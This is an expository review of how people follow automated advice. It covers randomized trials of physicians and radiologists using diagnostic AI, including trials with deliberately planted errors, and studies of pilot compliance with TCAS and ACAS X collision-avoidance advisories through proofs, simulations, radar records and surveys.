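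Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone cannot make the advice harmful, because using good information too little is still better than not using it. Double counting can make the advice harmful, and teaching radiologists to trust the AI more would correct b but make the double counting worse.

They propose sorting cases instead. Given how radiologists actually respond to the AI's prediction, most cases are best left to the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more cases would suit joint work. The X-ray model dates from 2019, so the balance between radiologist and AI has probably shifted since. The underweighting may be more general, because *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found it in an experiment where the AI gave a plain recommendation instead of a probability.

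### Physicians advised by language models

The first trials with language models were similarly discouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Access made no significant difference to their scores on written cases, although GPT-4 alone scored much higher than they did.

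Some of the same researchers then changed how physicians used the model. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) instructed a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, and criticise both. Of the 70 physicians, 27 saw the AI's opinion first and 43 gave their own first. The second group's initial answers served as the baseline.

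Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, an assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answer to sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions and could change their answers after seeing CORA's.

| Trial | Physicians | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
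|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 27 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, physician first | 43 | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The figures for Goh and colleagues are median scores, and CORA's 87.5% is calculated from the published counts. In the two later trials, physicians did clearly better with AI than without it. The AI alone still scored highest in every row, though its lead in the trial by Everett and colleagues could be due to chance.

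Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the 2024 trial, and they credit the improvement to the new way of working rather than to a better model. Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between different physicians in different trials. The AI's supposedly independent second opinion also often repeated the physician's diagnoses, which makes it less likely to correct a mistake. In a sample of cases where the physician answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first.

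People with the least knowledge may gain the most from assistance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with a language model got 77.5% of their top diagnoses right, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one.

A more recent trial used a much stronger model and asked for complete treatment plans. It continues the work of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical AI based on questions that generalists had sent to specialists. In April 2026, 101 American physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. AI access improved the plans, but physicians with AI scored lower than many AI systems alone.

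Physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out its recommendations that specialists considered appropriate. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the result would have been better than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's advice. This is clear under-reliance, and it made the plans worse because the physicians and GPT-5.4 had come up with different recommendations.

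The same research shows why a reviewer may be a weak safeguard against a language model's mistakes. Wu and colleagues estimated that following a system's advice directly could cause severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician can cross out a dangerous drug that the AI recommends, but if the AI fails to mention an essential test, the physician has to think of it independently.

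### When the advice is wrong

Most of these trials used the mistakes that the AI happened to make, which were often too few to study closely. Other researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues described such a trial in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

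| | 22 physicians with error-free advice | 22 physicians with errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases where both groups had good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the errors reduced correct top diagnoses in the affected cases by about 29 percentage points, to about 62%. The physicians therefore still reached the right diagnosis in most cases with flawed advice, but not nearly often enough for their judgment to be the main protection against a dangerous error. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

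*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones when the suggestions were wrong.

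Agarwal and colleagues, who found that radiologists give AI too little weight, showed them a probability for each disease. Dratsch and colleagues instead suggested a single category, and first gave people a reason to trust the suggestions. People probably find it harder to reject a definite answer from a source that has been right every time so far, which may explain why the two findings seem to conflict.

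The same may be true of an answer with references. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source CORA cited supported its answer, and then counted how often the physicians changed their minds.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician was wrong and adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
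| Physician was right and resisted CORA's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physicians saw support and 65.8% of the others, so apparent support was a useful clue. But it mainly made physicians more willing to accept any answer. They were better at telling right advice from wrong when they saw no support (d′ = 0.99) than when they saw support (d′ = 0.35). These figures are rough because only 48 cases involved wrong advice to a physician who had been right. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, and some physicians may have judged a source to be supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

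A second AI may help catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Some also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, although the interval was wide (1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two measures together, so it cannot show which one worked. The traffic light would also fail if all the models made the same mistake.

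Planted-error trials help estimate f_w, the chance that someone follows wrong advice. Their overall scores are a much weaker guide to the harm to expect in use, because real systems should be wrong far less than 30% or 50% of the time. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI's displayed answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings (2.3%). Pathologists lost accuracy by adopting a wrong answer in 12 readings, or 10% of the AI's errors and 0.2% of all readings.

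Even f_w may differ for a more reliable system, because people may stop checking its advice if they rarely see an error or never get feedback. The physicians in these trials also worked on selected cases without the interruptions and time pressure of routine care.

### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

The pattern is similar outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, combinations were most promising where people alone outperformed the AI, and in creating content.

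According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a later meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues was more positive, finding that clinicians with language models did better than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, though the results varied and the risk of publication bias was substantial. The two analyses are compatible, because Wang and colleagues compared assisted clinicians with unassisted ones, while Vaccaro and colleagues compared human-AI combinations with whichever of the two did better alone.

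A short calculation shows why it matters which partner is better. Let a be the share of cases in which the AI is right and the person is initially wrong, and b the share in which the person is right and the AI is wrong. If people follow right and wrong advice in these cases at rates f_r and f_w, then, assuming they keep answers that the AI agrees with,

- advice improves on the person alone if a·f_r > b·f_w
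- the combination improves on the AI alone if b(1−f_w) > a(1−f_r).

To meet the second condition, people must catch more of the AI's errors than the number of its right answers they reject. The physicians did not meet it, and the published counts for CORA show by how much.

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

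Physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where it would have corrected them, and kept their own in 31 of the 48 where they were right and CORA was wrong. They therefore rejected 61 correct answers and avoided 31 errors. Always accepting CORA's answer would have given 644 correct decisions out of 736, compared with the 608 that physicians reached. Choosing the correct answer whenever either CORA or the physician had it would have given 692, or 94%, so the physicians' judgment could have improved on CORA's answers.

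Berger and colleagues found that people adopted 34% of right advice and rejected 80% of wrong advice, which could explain the pattern in the meta-analysis. At those rates, the combination beats a more accurate AI only if b, the share of cases that only the person gets right, is at least 83% of a, the share that only the AI gets right. The person must therefore be almost as good as the AI. The combination beats a more accurate person as long as a is at least 59% of b. Reluctance to take advice does less harm when the person is more accurate than the AI.

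As AI improves, a tends to grow and b to shrink, so giving a person the final say will increasingly reduce average accuracy unless f_r rises close to 100%. These comparisons count every mistake equally, but a safety case should weigh mistakes by the harm they cause. In the CORA trial, the physicians' judgement would have been worth keeping if the errors they caught were, on average, at least twice as harmful as the errors they caused by rejecting right answers.

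## Proofs and simulations of aircraft collision avoidance

Engineers evaluate collision-avoidance systems by proving theorems about them and simulating them in large numbers of encounters. They can't run trials on airliners that are about to collide the way researchers can have doctors work through the same cases with and without an AI system. Both proofs and simulations require an assumption about how pilots respond to the advice, and the results depend heavily on that assumption.

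### How TCAS and ACAS X choose their advice

All large passenger and cargo aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), now in a version called TCAS II. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how it works:

1. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, direction and altitude.
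2. It extends the flight paths in straight lines to predict how soon and how closely the aircraft will pass.
3. If another aircraft may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, which tells the crew to look for it and get ready.
4. If the predicted time and distance are both too small, TCAS compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that gives more separation and issues a resolution advisory with the gentlest rate that is enough.

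Resolution advisories are always vertical. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages to keep their advice compatible, so that they don't, for example, tell both crews to climb. The comparison in step 4 assumes that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, so the choice of advice depends on a prediction of how the pilot will react.

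ACAS X replaces the hand-written rules of its predecessor, TCAS, with a table of numbers. The developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, with a large penalty for a near mid-air collision and small penalties for alerting the crew or reversing earlier advice. A computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision to calculate the expected penalty for each advisory in each situation. In flight, the system checks the table once a second and picks the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. ACAS Xa is the version for large airliners.

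A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The proofs and simulations below all use this definition.

### What the proofs assume about the pilot

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) contains the main proofs for ACAS X. The theorem is that if the other aircraft starts in the safe region for an advisory, and the pilot's own aircraft then moves as advised, no near mid-air collision follows. To find the safe region for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues trace the weakest climb that still counts as obeying it. The other aircraft is safe if it stays far enough below this path, because any stronger climb only increases the separation. A computer program, KeYmaera X, checked the proofs.

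Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, state the theorem for a loop in which the system issues a safe advisory or keeps the old one, the aircraft accelerates as the advisory requires, and both aircraft move. The loop assumes that the pilot complies, so the theorem doesn't cover a pilot who refuses. They also shorten one of the proofs from more than 200 steps to 16. This should make it easier to repeat when the design changes, but the shorter proof relies on the same assumption about the pilot.

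Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, let the other aircraft manoeuvre too. They treat the encounter as a game and prove that, from a safe start, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision, whatever the other aircraft does within set limits. The 2016 theorems guarantee that every response that obeys the advisory is safe. The 2021 theorems cover more encounters but guarantee only that a safe response exists, not that the pilot will fly it.

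| Proof | Delay before the pilot responds | What the pilot then does | Other aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues, Theorem 1 | None | Accelerates at g/4 or more until reaching the advised vertical rate, then keeps to it | Flies straight at a constant speed |
| Jeannin and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Up to 5 seconds, or 3 for a strengthened advisory | The same, but at g/3 or more for a strengthened advisory | Flies straight at a constant speed |
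| Cleaveland and colleagues, basic game | None | Picks a suitable acceleration within the aircraft's limits | May manoeuvre within limits |

The delays and accelerations in the first two rows come from the ACAS X specification, but the theorems hold for any values a designer chooses.

The delay has a large effect on what counts as safe. Suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, and one pilot is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. A pilot who responds immediately at g/4 gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. One who flies level for 5 seconds first needs 10.6 seconds. But Theorem 2 allows any vertical acceleration during the delay up to a limit, usually g/2, even in the wrong direction. In the worst case, the aircraft is descending at about 80 feet per second when the pilot starts to respond, and it gets 100 feet above its original altitude about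 45 seconds after the advisory. TCAS uses alert thresholds of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, so an advisory with that timing would not be provably safe here. Few pilots would dive for five seconds after being told to climb, but the example shows how much earlier an advisory must come to guarantee safety against everything a pilot might do.

ACAS X designers told Jeannin and colleagues that requiring each advisory to be safe by itself was too restrictive. Early in an encounter, the system often gives mild advice that is enough for only a few seconds and relies on stronger advice later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore defined a "safeable" advisory as one that is already safe or that later advice can still make safe. Safety then depends on the pilot obeying the later advisory as well. It also requires an upper limit on how strongly the pilot responds to the first advisory, because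 a pilot who climbs too fast may not be able to reverse in time.

None of these theorems proves that ACAS X always gives safe advice. The system's central table divides encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to verify directly, so Jeannin and colleagues compared its advice with their safe regions and found some situations in which the two conflicted. Where the advice and the safe regions agree, ACAS X has a strong output guarantee, which becomes a joint guarantee only for pilots who respond as the proof assumes.

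### The standard pilot and the usual correction

Simulations can include pilots who don't respond, but most start from a pilot who always does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) defines a standard pilot who responds to a first advisory after 5 seconds and to later ones after 2.5 seconds. If the vertical rate has to change, this pilot accelerates at 0.25 g, or at 0.35 g when an advisory reverses direction or requires a faster climb or descent.

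Stroeve (2023), in *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?*, describes the usual correction for pilots who don't respond. Analysts simulate each encounter twice, once with both crews responding and once with one crew ignoring all advice. If R is the probability of a response, they estimate the probability of a near collision as

P = R·P_both + (1−R)·P_one,

where P_both is the probability when both crews respond and P_one the probability when one doesn't.

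This leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. It also assumes a crew that ignores the first advisory ignores all later ones, and that every response has the standard delay and strength. R is also usually the same in every encounter.

If each crew responds independently with probability R, the full average has three terms:

P = R²·P_both + 2R(1−R)·P_one + (1−R)²·P_none.

P_none, the probability when neither crew responds, is the risk without a collision-avoidance system. Its weight is only 1% when R is 0.9, but P_none can be hundreds of times larger than P_one.

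### A simulation with pilots who do not respond

Stroeve, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, compared TCAS II with a development version of ACAS Xa in a Monte Carlo simulation. The main tests used four sets of 50,000 encounters, all of which would have ended in a near collision without advice. Stroeve ran each encounter 20 times, randomly varying the sensor errors and, in some tests, the pilot responses.

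The table shows the share of these encounters that still ended in a near collision. The "usual correction" column applies the two-term formula above to Stroeve's figures, with R = 0.9.

| Encounters and system | Both crews respond | One crew never responds | Usual correction | 10% of crews never respond | 10% ignore the first advisory but may follow later ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight paths, TCAS II | 0.0001% | 0.48% | 0.05% | 1.11% | 0.12% |
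| Straight paths, ACAS Xa | 0 | 0.22% | 0.02% | 1.03% | 0.14% |
| Turns, TCAS II | 0.21% | 1.06% | 0.29% | 1.34% | 0.39% |
| Turns, ACAS Xa | 0.005% | 1.03% | 0.11% | 1.19% | 0.31% |
| Vertical changes, TCAS II | 0.18% | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1.63% | 0.47% |
| Vertical changes, ACAS Xa | 0.16% | 1.53% | 0.30% | 1.54% | 0.43% |
| Turns and vertical changes, TCAS II | 0.39% | 3.33% | 0.69% | 1.95% | 0.76% |
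| Turns and vertical changes, ACAS Xa | 0.34% | 3.98% | 0.71% | 2.11% | 0.95% |

With standard pilots, at most 0.4% of encounters still ended in a near collision. When 10% of crews never responded, the figure was 1.0% to 2.1%. The two systems differed by no more than about 0.2 percentage points in either case, while non-response added at least 1 point for both systems in every set. More responsive pilots could therefore improve safety here much more than a better system could.

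When 10% of crews never respond, at least 1% of encounters end in a near collision, however good the advice is. Neither crew responds in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of encounters, and every encounter in these sets leads to a near collision if neither crew acts. The usual correction omits the encounters where neither crew responds, so for TCAS II on straight paths it gives 0.05% instead of the simulated 1.11%. The three-term formula gives 1.09%.

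A single crew that did not follow its advice also multiplied the risk by between 8.5 and 11.8 in encounters with vertical changes, with or without turns. Such a crew can make the other crew's advice useless. In one simulated encounter, TCAS told a crew already descending at about 2,300 feet per minute to keep descending and then to increase the rate to 2,500. This would have worked if the other crew had followed its own advice to level off and climb, but it didn't, and the aircraft passed 53 feet apart vertically. With slightly different sensor errors, TCAS told the first crew to level off and climb instead, and the vertical separation was 1,380 feet.

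Risk was much lower when crews could reconsider. In the last column, a crew follows the next advisory with 90% probability if it ignored the previous one and 95% if it followed it. If each crew receives one further advisory, the share of encounters in which neither crew ever responds would fall from 1% to about 0.01%. The actual benefit is smaller because some encounters have no second advisory and a late response leaves less time to move apart. This model is probably closer to real behaviour, since European radar data show better compliance with later advisories than with first ones.

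The 1% floor also depends on the two crews deciding independently. If one crew's failure to follow the advice raised the chance of the other's from 10% to 30%, for instance because good visibility led both to trust their own eyes, the floor would be 3%. But crews who see each other can often avoid a collision without the system, and the simulation doesn't account for this. It also leaves out crews who manoeuvre against the advice, as one did before the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany.

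Following every advisory can also cause near collisions. Stroeve also simulated encounters in which the aircraft would have narrowly missed each other without the advice, with both crews always responding. In the hardest set, the advice caused a near collision in 0.03% of encounters with TCAS II and 0.05% with ACAS Xa. These rates are much lower than those in the table, but such encounters may be far more common than those heading for a near collision, so the total harm depends on how often each type occurs.

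The percentages don't show how dangerous flying is, because Stroeve generated the encounters by drawing speeds, turns and climbs from uniform ranges, which makes difficult combinations more common than in real airspace. The closest approach was always at about 12,000 feet, and both aircraft always had the same system. The finding that non-response matters more than the choice of system is more reliable than any individual figure. In a European validation study that Stroeve cites, ACAS Xa was 16% to 24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed the advice, and 47% safer when one pilot didn't. Even a 47% reduction in risk is small compared with the effect of one crew not responding, which multiplied the risk by at least five in every set of Stroeve's encounters.

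### Advice designed for uncertain pilots

A designer can also take uncertain responses into account when computing the advice, much as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet fit advice to expected adherence. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, tested this with an early form of the ACAS X method. They computed advice for three kinds of pilot:

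- A perfect pilot responds to every advisory in a fixed, predictable way.
- A pilot who drops old advice has a one-in-six chance each second of responding to a first advisory, for an average delay of 5 seconds. When the advice changes, this pilot has a one-in-four chance of following the new advisory and otherwise stops following any.
- A pilot who continues old advice has the same chances of responding, but otherwise keeps flying the previous advisory after it changes.

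They then tested each set of advice, and TCAS, with all three kinds of pilot in half a million simulated encounters. The table shows near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

| Simulated pilot | Advice for a perfect pilot | Advice for a pilot who drops old advice | Advice for a pilot who continues old advice | TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 5.8 | 5.9 | 7.3 | 11.3 |
| Drops old advice | 14.0 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 |
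| Continues old advice | 9.3 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 20.6 |

Advice designed for perfect pilots was 142% riskier with pilots who drop old advice than with perfect pilots, and 61% riskier with pilots who keep following old advice. Advice designed for pilots who drop old advice was nearly as good with perfect pilots and much better with imperfect ones. It produced alerts in 12.9% of encounters, compared with 11.5% for advice designed for perfect pilots and 47.5% for TCAS. The extra alerts could offset some of the benefit if they make pilots less willing to respond, but willingness is fixed in the models.

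The advice also depends on how the system models pilots' responses. If every pilot takes exactly 5 seconds to respond, an alert less than 5 seconds before a potential collision is useless, so the best policy is not to issue one. Kochenderfer and colleagues show that later alerts become worthwhile once the model allows for quicker responses. When the model includes the possibility that pilots continue following old advice, the system reverses a descent in more situations, to allow for the extra seconds before they change direction. It also uses the aircraft's vertical rate to update its estimate of whether the pilot is complying, and chooses the next advisory based on this estimate.

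These tests mostly cover pilots who respond slowly rather than refuse. A simulated pilot has only about a 3% chance of not having responded to an unchanged first advisory after 20 seconds. The other aircraft had no collision-avoidance system, so the tests did not cover cases where both crews stay silent.

ACAS X now uses a wide range of response delays in its optimisation, but it is still sensitive to them. Stroeve ran another test in which both crews always responded, but with random variation in their timing and acceleration. In encounters with turns or vertical changes, the variation increased near collisions by 13% to 30% for TCAS II and by at least 34% for ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa still had fewer near collisions than TCAS II in most sets of encounters, but slightly more in the hardest set (0.49% against 0.46%).

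### When response varies with the encounter

A model can have the right average response rate and still underestimate the risk if pilots respond least when a response is most needed. Londner and Moss (2018), in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, used American radar records to predict pilots' responses from the features of each encounter. The two strongest predictors were whether the advice reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent and whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. The other predictors were whether the advice was to climb or descend, the horizontal distance between the aircraft, and the vertical rate.

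Londner and Moss simulated TCAS in nearly 4 million encounters and analysed those that began with an instruction to climb or descend. They compared a model in which every crew responded with 66% probability with one in which the probability varied but averaged 66%. Risk was 21% higher in the second model when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did.

A single value of R can misstate the risk when crews respond more often in some kinds of encounter than in others (selective adherence). Suppose that responding reduces the chance of a near collision by 80 percentage points in half of all encounters and by 10 in the other half. If crews respond 66% of the time in both kinds, advice prevents near collisions in 29.7% of encounters. If they respond 50% of the time in the first kind and 82% in the second, the average is still 66%, but advice prevents near collisions in only 24.1%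 of encounters. Using the average for both kinds would therefore underestimate the risk. It would overestimate the risk if crews responded more often in the first kind.

The 21% may be too high because the model assigned low response rates to some head-on encounters in which a response was essential. Those rates came partly from real encounters with similar recorded features, in which the pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the advice. Radar doesn't record what a pilot can see, and real encounters that would end in a near collision without advice are too rare to supply better data.

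The result still matters for design because, as with the simulated drivers of Ma and colleagues, the best manoeuvre is not always the best one to recommend. Londner and Moss point out that a climb may be safer than a descent under the standard pilot model, but a descent may be the better advice if pilots are more likely to follow it. Testing with a single response rate can also make two systems look equally safe even if pilots tend to ignore one of them in the most dangerous encounters.

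## Flight records, pilot surveys and an accident

Simulations of collision avoidance need a figure for how often pilots follow resolution advisories. Aircraft transmit a message to the ground when TCAS issues an advisory, so researchers can use radar records to compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), a study by the European air-traffic agency EUROCONTROL, lists earlier estimates that pilots fail to follow between 1% and 35% of advisories. The lowest estimate came from keyword searches of incident databases, and the highest counted every kind of incorrect response, including climbing or descending at the wrong speed.

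### American radar records

The largest set of records comes from radars near big American airports. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, analysed 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. This is a lenient test, since the advised rate is 1,500 feet per minute.

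| Encounters | Share of all encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 56% |
| Approaches to parallel runways | 32% | 45% |
| All others | 68% | 62% |
| All others, told to climb | 46% | 58% |
| All others, told to descend | 22% | 69% |

Pilots responded least when the advice reversed what they were already doing. They followed only 7% of such advisories on approaches to parallel runways, compared with 47% in other encounters. Nearly all of the parallel-runway advisories were instructions to climb, so obeying would have meant abandoning the landing, often because of a neighbouring aircraft that the pilots could see.

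An aircraft can also pass the test when its pilot ignores the advisory, for example if it is already descending at 400 feet per minute when TCAS tells it to descend. Some of the difference between climb and descend advisories may therefore come from the many aircraft near airports that were already descending.

### Two ways to score the same response

European researchers set a stricter test and then had to revise it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, from a year of radar data over the busiest part of Europe. They scored the responses in two ways:

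- Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical rate after 8 seconds.
- Method B checks whether the aircraft has changed its vertical rate as much as a standard pilot could have done in that time.

A standard pilot in level flight responds after 5 seconds and then needs about 3.1 seconds to reach a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. The total of 8.1 seconds is slightly longer than the test allows, but the pilot still passes because both methods accept a rate up to 300 feet per minute too low. A standard pilot who is climbing at 1,000 feet per minute when told to descend will be descending at only about 450 feet per minute after 8 seconds, which Method A counts as a failure but Method B does not.

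The table compares the two methods for the 1,029 climb, descend and level-off advisories that both could score.

| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend, Method A | Climb or descend, Method B | Level off, Method A | Level off, Method B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 24% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| Too weak | 61% | 39% | 11% | 28% |
| No response | not separate | 23% | not separate | 4% |
| Opposite | 12% | 3% | 42% | 0.1% |
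| Excessive | 3% | 3% | 5% | 5% |

Overall, pilots followed 38% of advisories by Method A and 55% by Method B. The most striking difference is in level-off advisories, with 315 "opposite" responses by Method A and 1 by Method B. These advisories usually go to aircraft climbing or descending quickly towards their assigned altitude, at an average of more than 2,100 feet per minute in the cases Michalski and Drozdowski checked. A standard pilot climbing at that speed would still be climbing at about 650 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method A can count this as flying the wrong way, although the pilot is levelling off as instructed. Method B counts a response as opposite only if the vertical rate has changed in the wrong direction.

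The first edition of the study, in 2020, used only Method A and found that pilots flew opposite to 33% of advisories. FlightGlobal reported the finding, and associations of pilots and controllers called the trend alarming. The figure is 1% by Method B.

The same radar data can therefore give very different adherence rates, depending on the definition. If any movement in the right direction counts as following, the rate is 90% for all advisories and 73% for those to climb or descend. In the other 10% and 27% of cases, crews did nothing or went the wrong way. Readers can infer little about risk from a safety case that quotes "90% adherence" or "38% adherence" without a definition, because a crew that responds weakly may still gain enough separation, while one that does not respond gains none.

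The strict test does not fully explain the poor results for climb and descend advisories. Both methods show that after 12 seconds, pilots had followed 21% of climb advisories and 31% of descend advisories. Pilots may also have had up to 4 seconds more than the measured time, because the radar system can record an advisory that long after it begins.

Sixty-three crews with a climb or descend advisory had not responded after 8 seconds. For 22 of them, the advisory ended within the next 4 seconds. Of the other 41, only one had begun to respond by then, and weakly, while four had started to move the wrong way. The simulated pilots of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer had a one-in-six chance of responding each second, and at that rate about half of the 41 would have responded in those 4 seconds. Most of these crews were therefore not just slow, and models that treat non-response as a long delay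 are probably too optimistic.

Weak responses may have a different cause. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites cockpit recordings, which are more precise than radar, of 79 advisories from four European airlines. Pilots took about 5 seconds to react to a first advisory, as the standard model assumes, but mostly accelerated more gently than it requires. In the paper's simulations, 10% of crews did not respond, which matches the European figure for all advisories. If each crew independently failed to respond 27% of the time, the rate for climb and descend advisories, neither crew would respond in about 7% of encounters, instead of 1%.

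Crews complied with second advisories more often than with first ones (48% against 38% by Method A), but more than 80% of the second advisories weakened the first because the aircraft already had enough separation. When the second advisory called for a stronger or reversed manoeuvre, more than half of the crews responded too weakly or went the wrong way. In an older EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, reported by Fortune (2015), about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a first warning and 36% after a follow-up.

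Some crews could not have received advice on how to avoid another aircraft. In 14 days of data on 122,068 airline flights, 0.6% spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. In most of these cases, the crew had probably selected the wrong setting. Another 1.4% of flights had no working TCAS.

### What pilots say about refusing

Radar data cannot show why a pilot did nothing, so EUROCONTROL surveyed 3,800 pilots online. Of these, 1,387 had received at least one resolution advisory in the previous five years. Among the 1,321 who answered further questions, 194 (14.7%) had been involved in a case where the crew could not follow the advisory or did not follow it precisely. EUROCONTROL used the number of advisories that pilots recalled to estimate that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories.

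The survey figure is close to the 10% from Method B, but the agreement may be a coincidence. The survey asked about advisories "not precisely followed", which should include the weak responses that made up another 31% of the radar cases. Pilots may not notice or remember that they climbed too slowly. The survey was also voluntary and asked pilots to report breaking a rule.

The main reasons, from about 130 answers, were:

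| Reason for not following | Share |
|---|---|
| Had the other aircraft in sight or was already avoiding it | 45% |
| The advisory ended before the crew could respond | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 11% |
| Did not trust the system | 5% |
| Contradictory instructions from a controller | 4% |

Visual contact could explain why pilots were less likely to follow advisories at low altitude. About 46% of the advisories they did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. But it cannot fully explain the radar data, in which weak responses to climb advisories were common at all altitudes. The survey also found no effect of advisory type, whereas the American records show that pilots follow climb advisories less often than descend advisories.

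### Which refusals were justified

*TCAS RA Survey*, SKYbrary's summary of the study, classifies about 38% of the refusals as possibly legitimate. In 14%, following the advisory could have endangered the aircraft, for example by flying it into the ground. In another 24%, the advisory was too short, false, or caused by two runways being close together. The summary does not count seeing the other aircraft as a valid reason.

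American guidance has been more permissive. According to Londner and Moss, it allows crews not to respond when they have definitely identified the other aircraft and can keep safely clear of it. A decision not to respond can therefore violate European rules even when American guidance permits it.

The American position has some merit. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51% of American advisories went to aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. In their own data, aircraft whose pilots did not respond often passed each other at 500 or 1,000 feet, the standard vertical separations. Many level-off advisories are also unnecessary in hindsight. Drozdowski and Michalski explain in *What's Going On Up There?* that TCAS has no information about whether the pilots of a fast-climbing aircraft plan to level off 1,000 feet below the next one.

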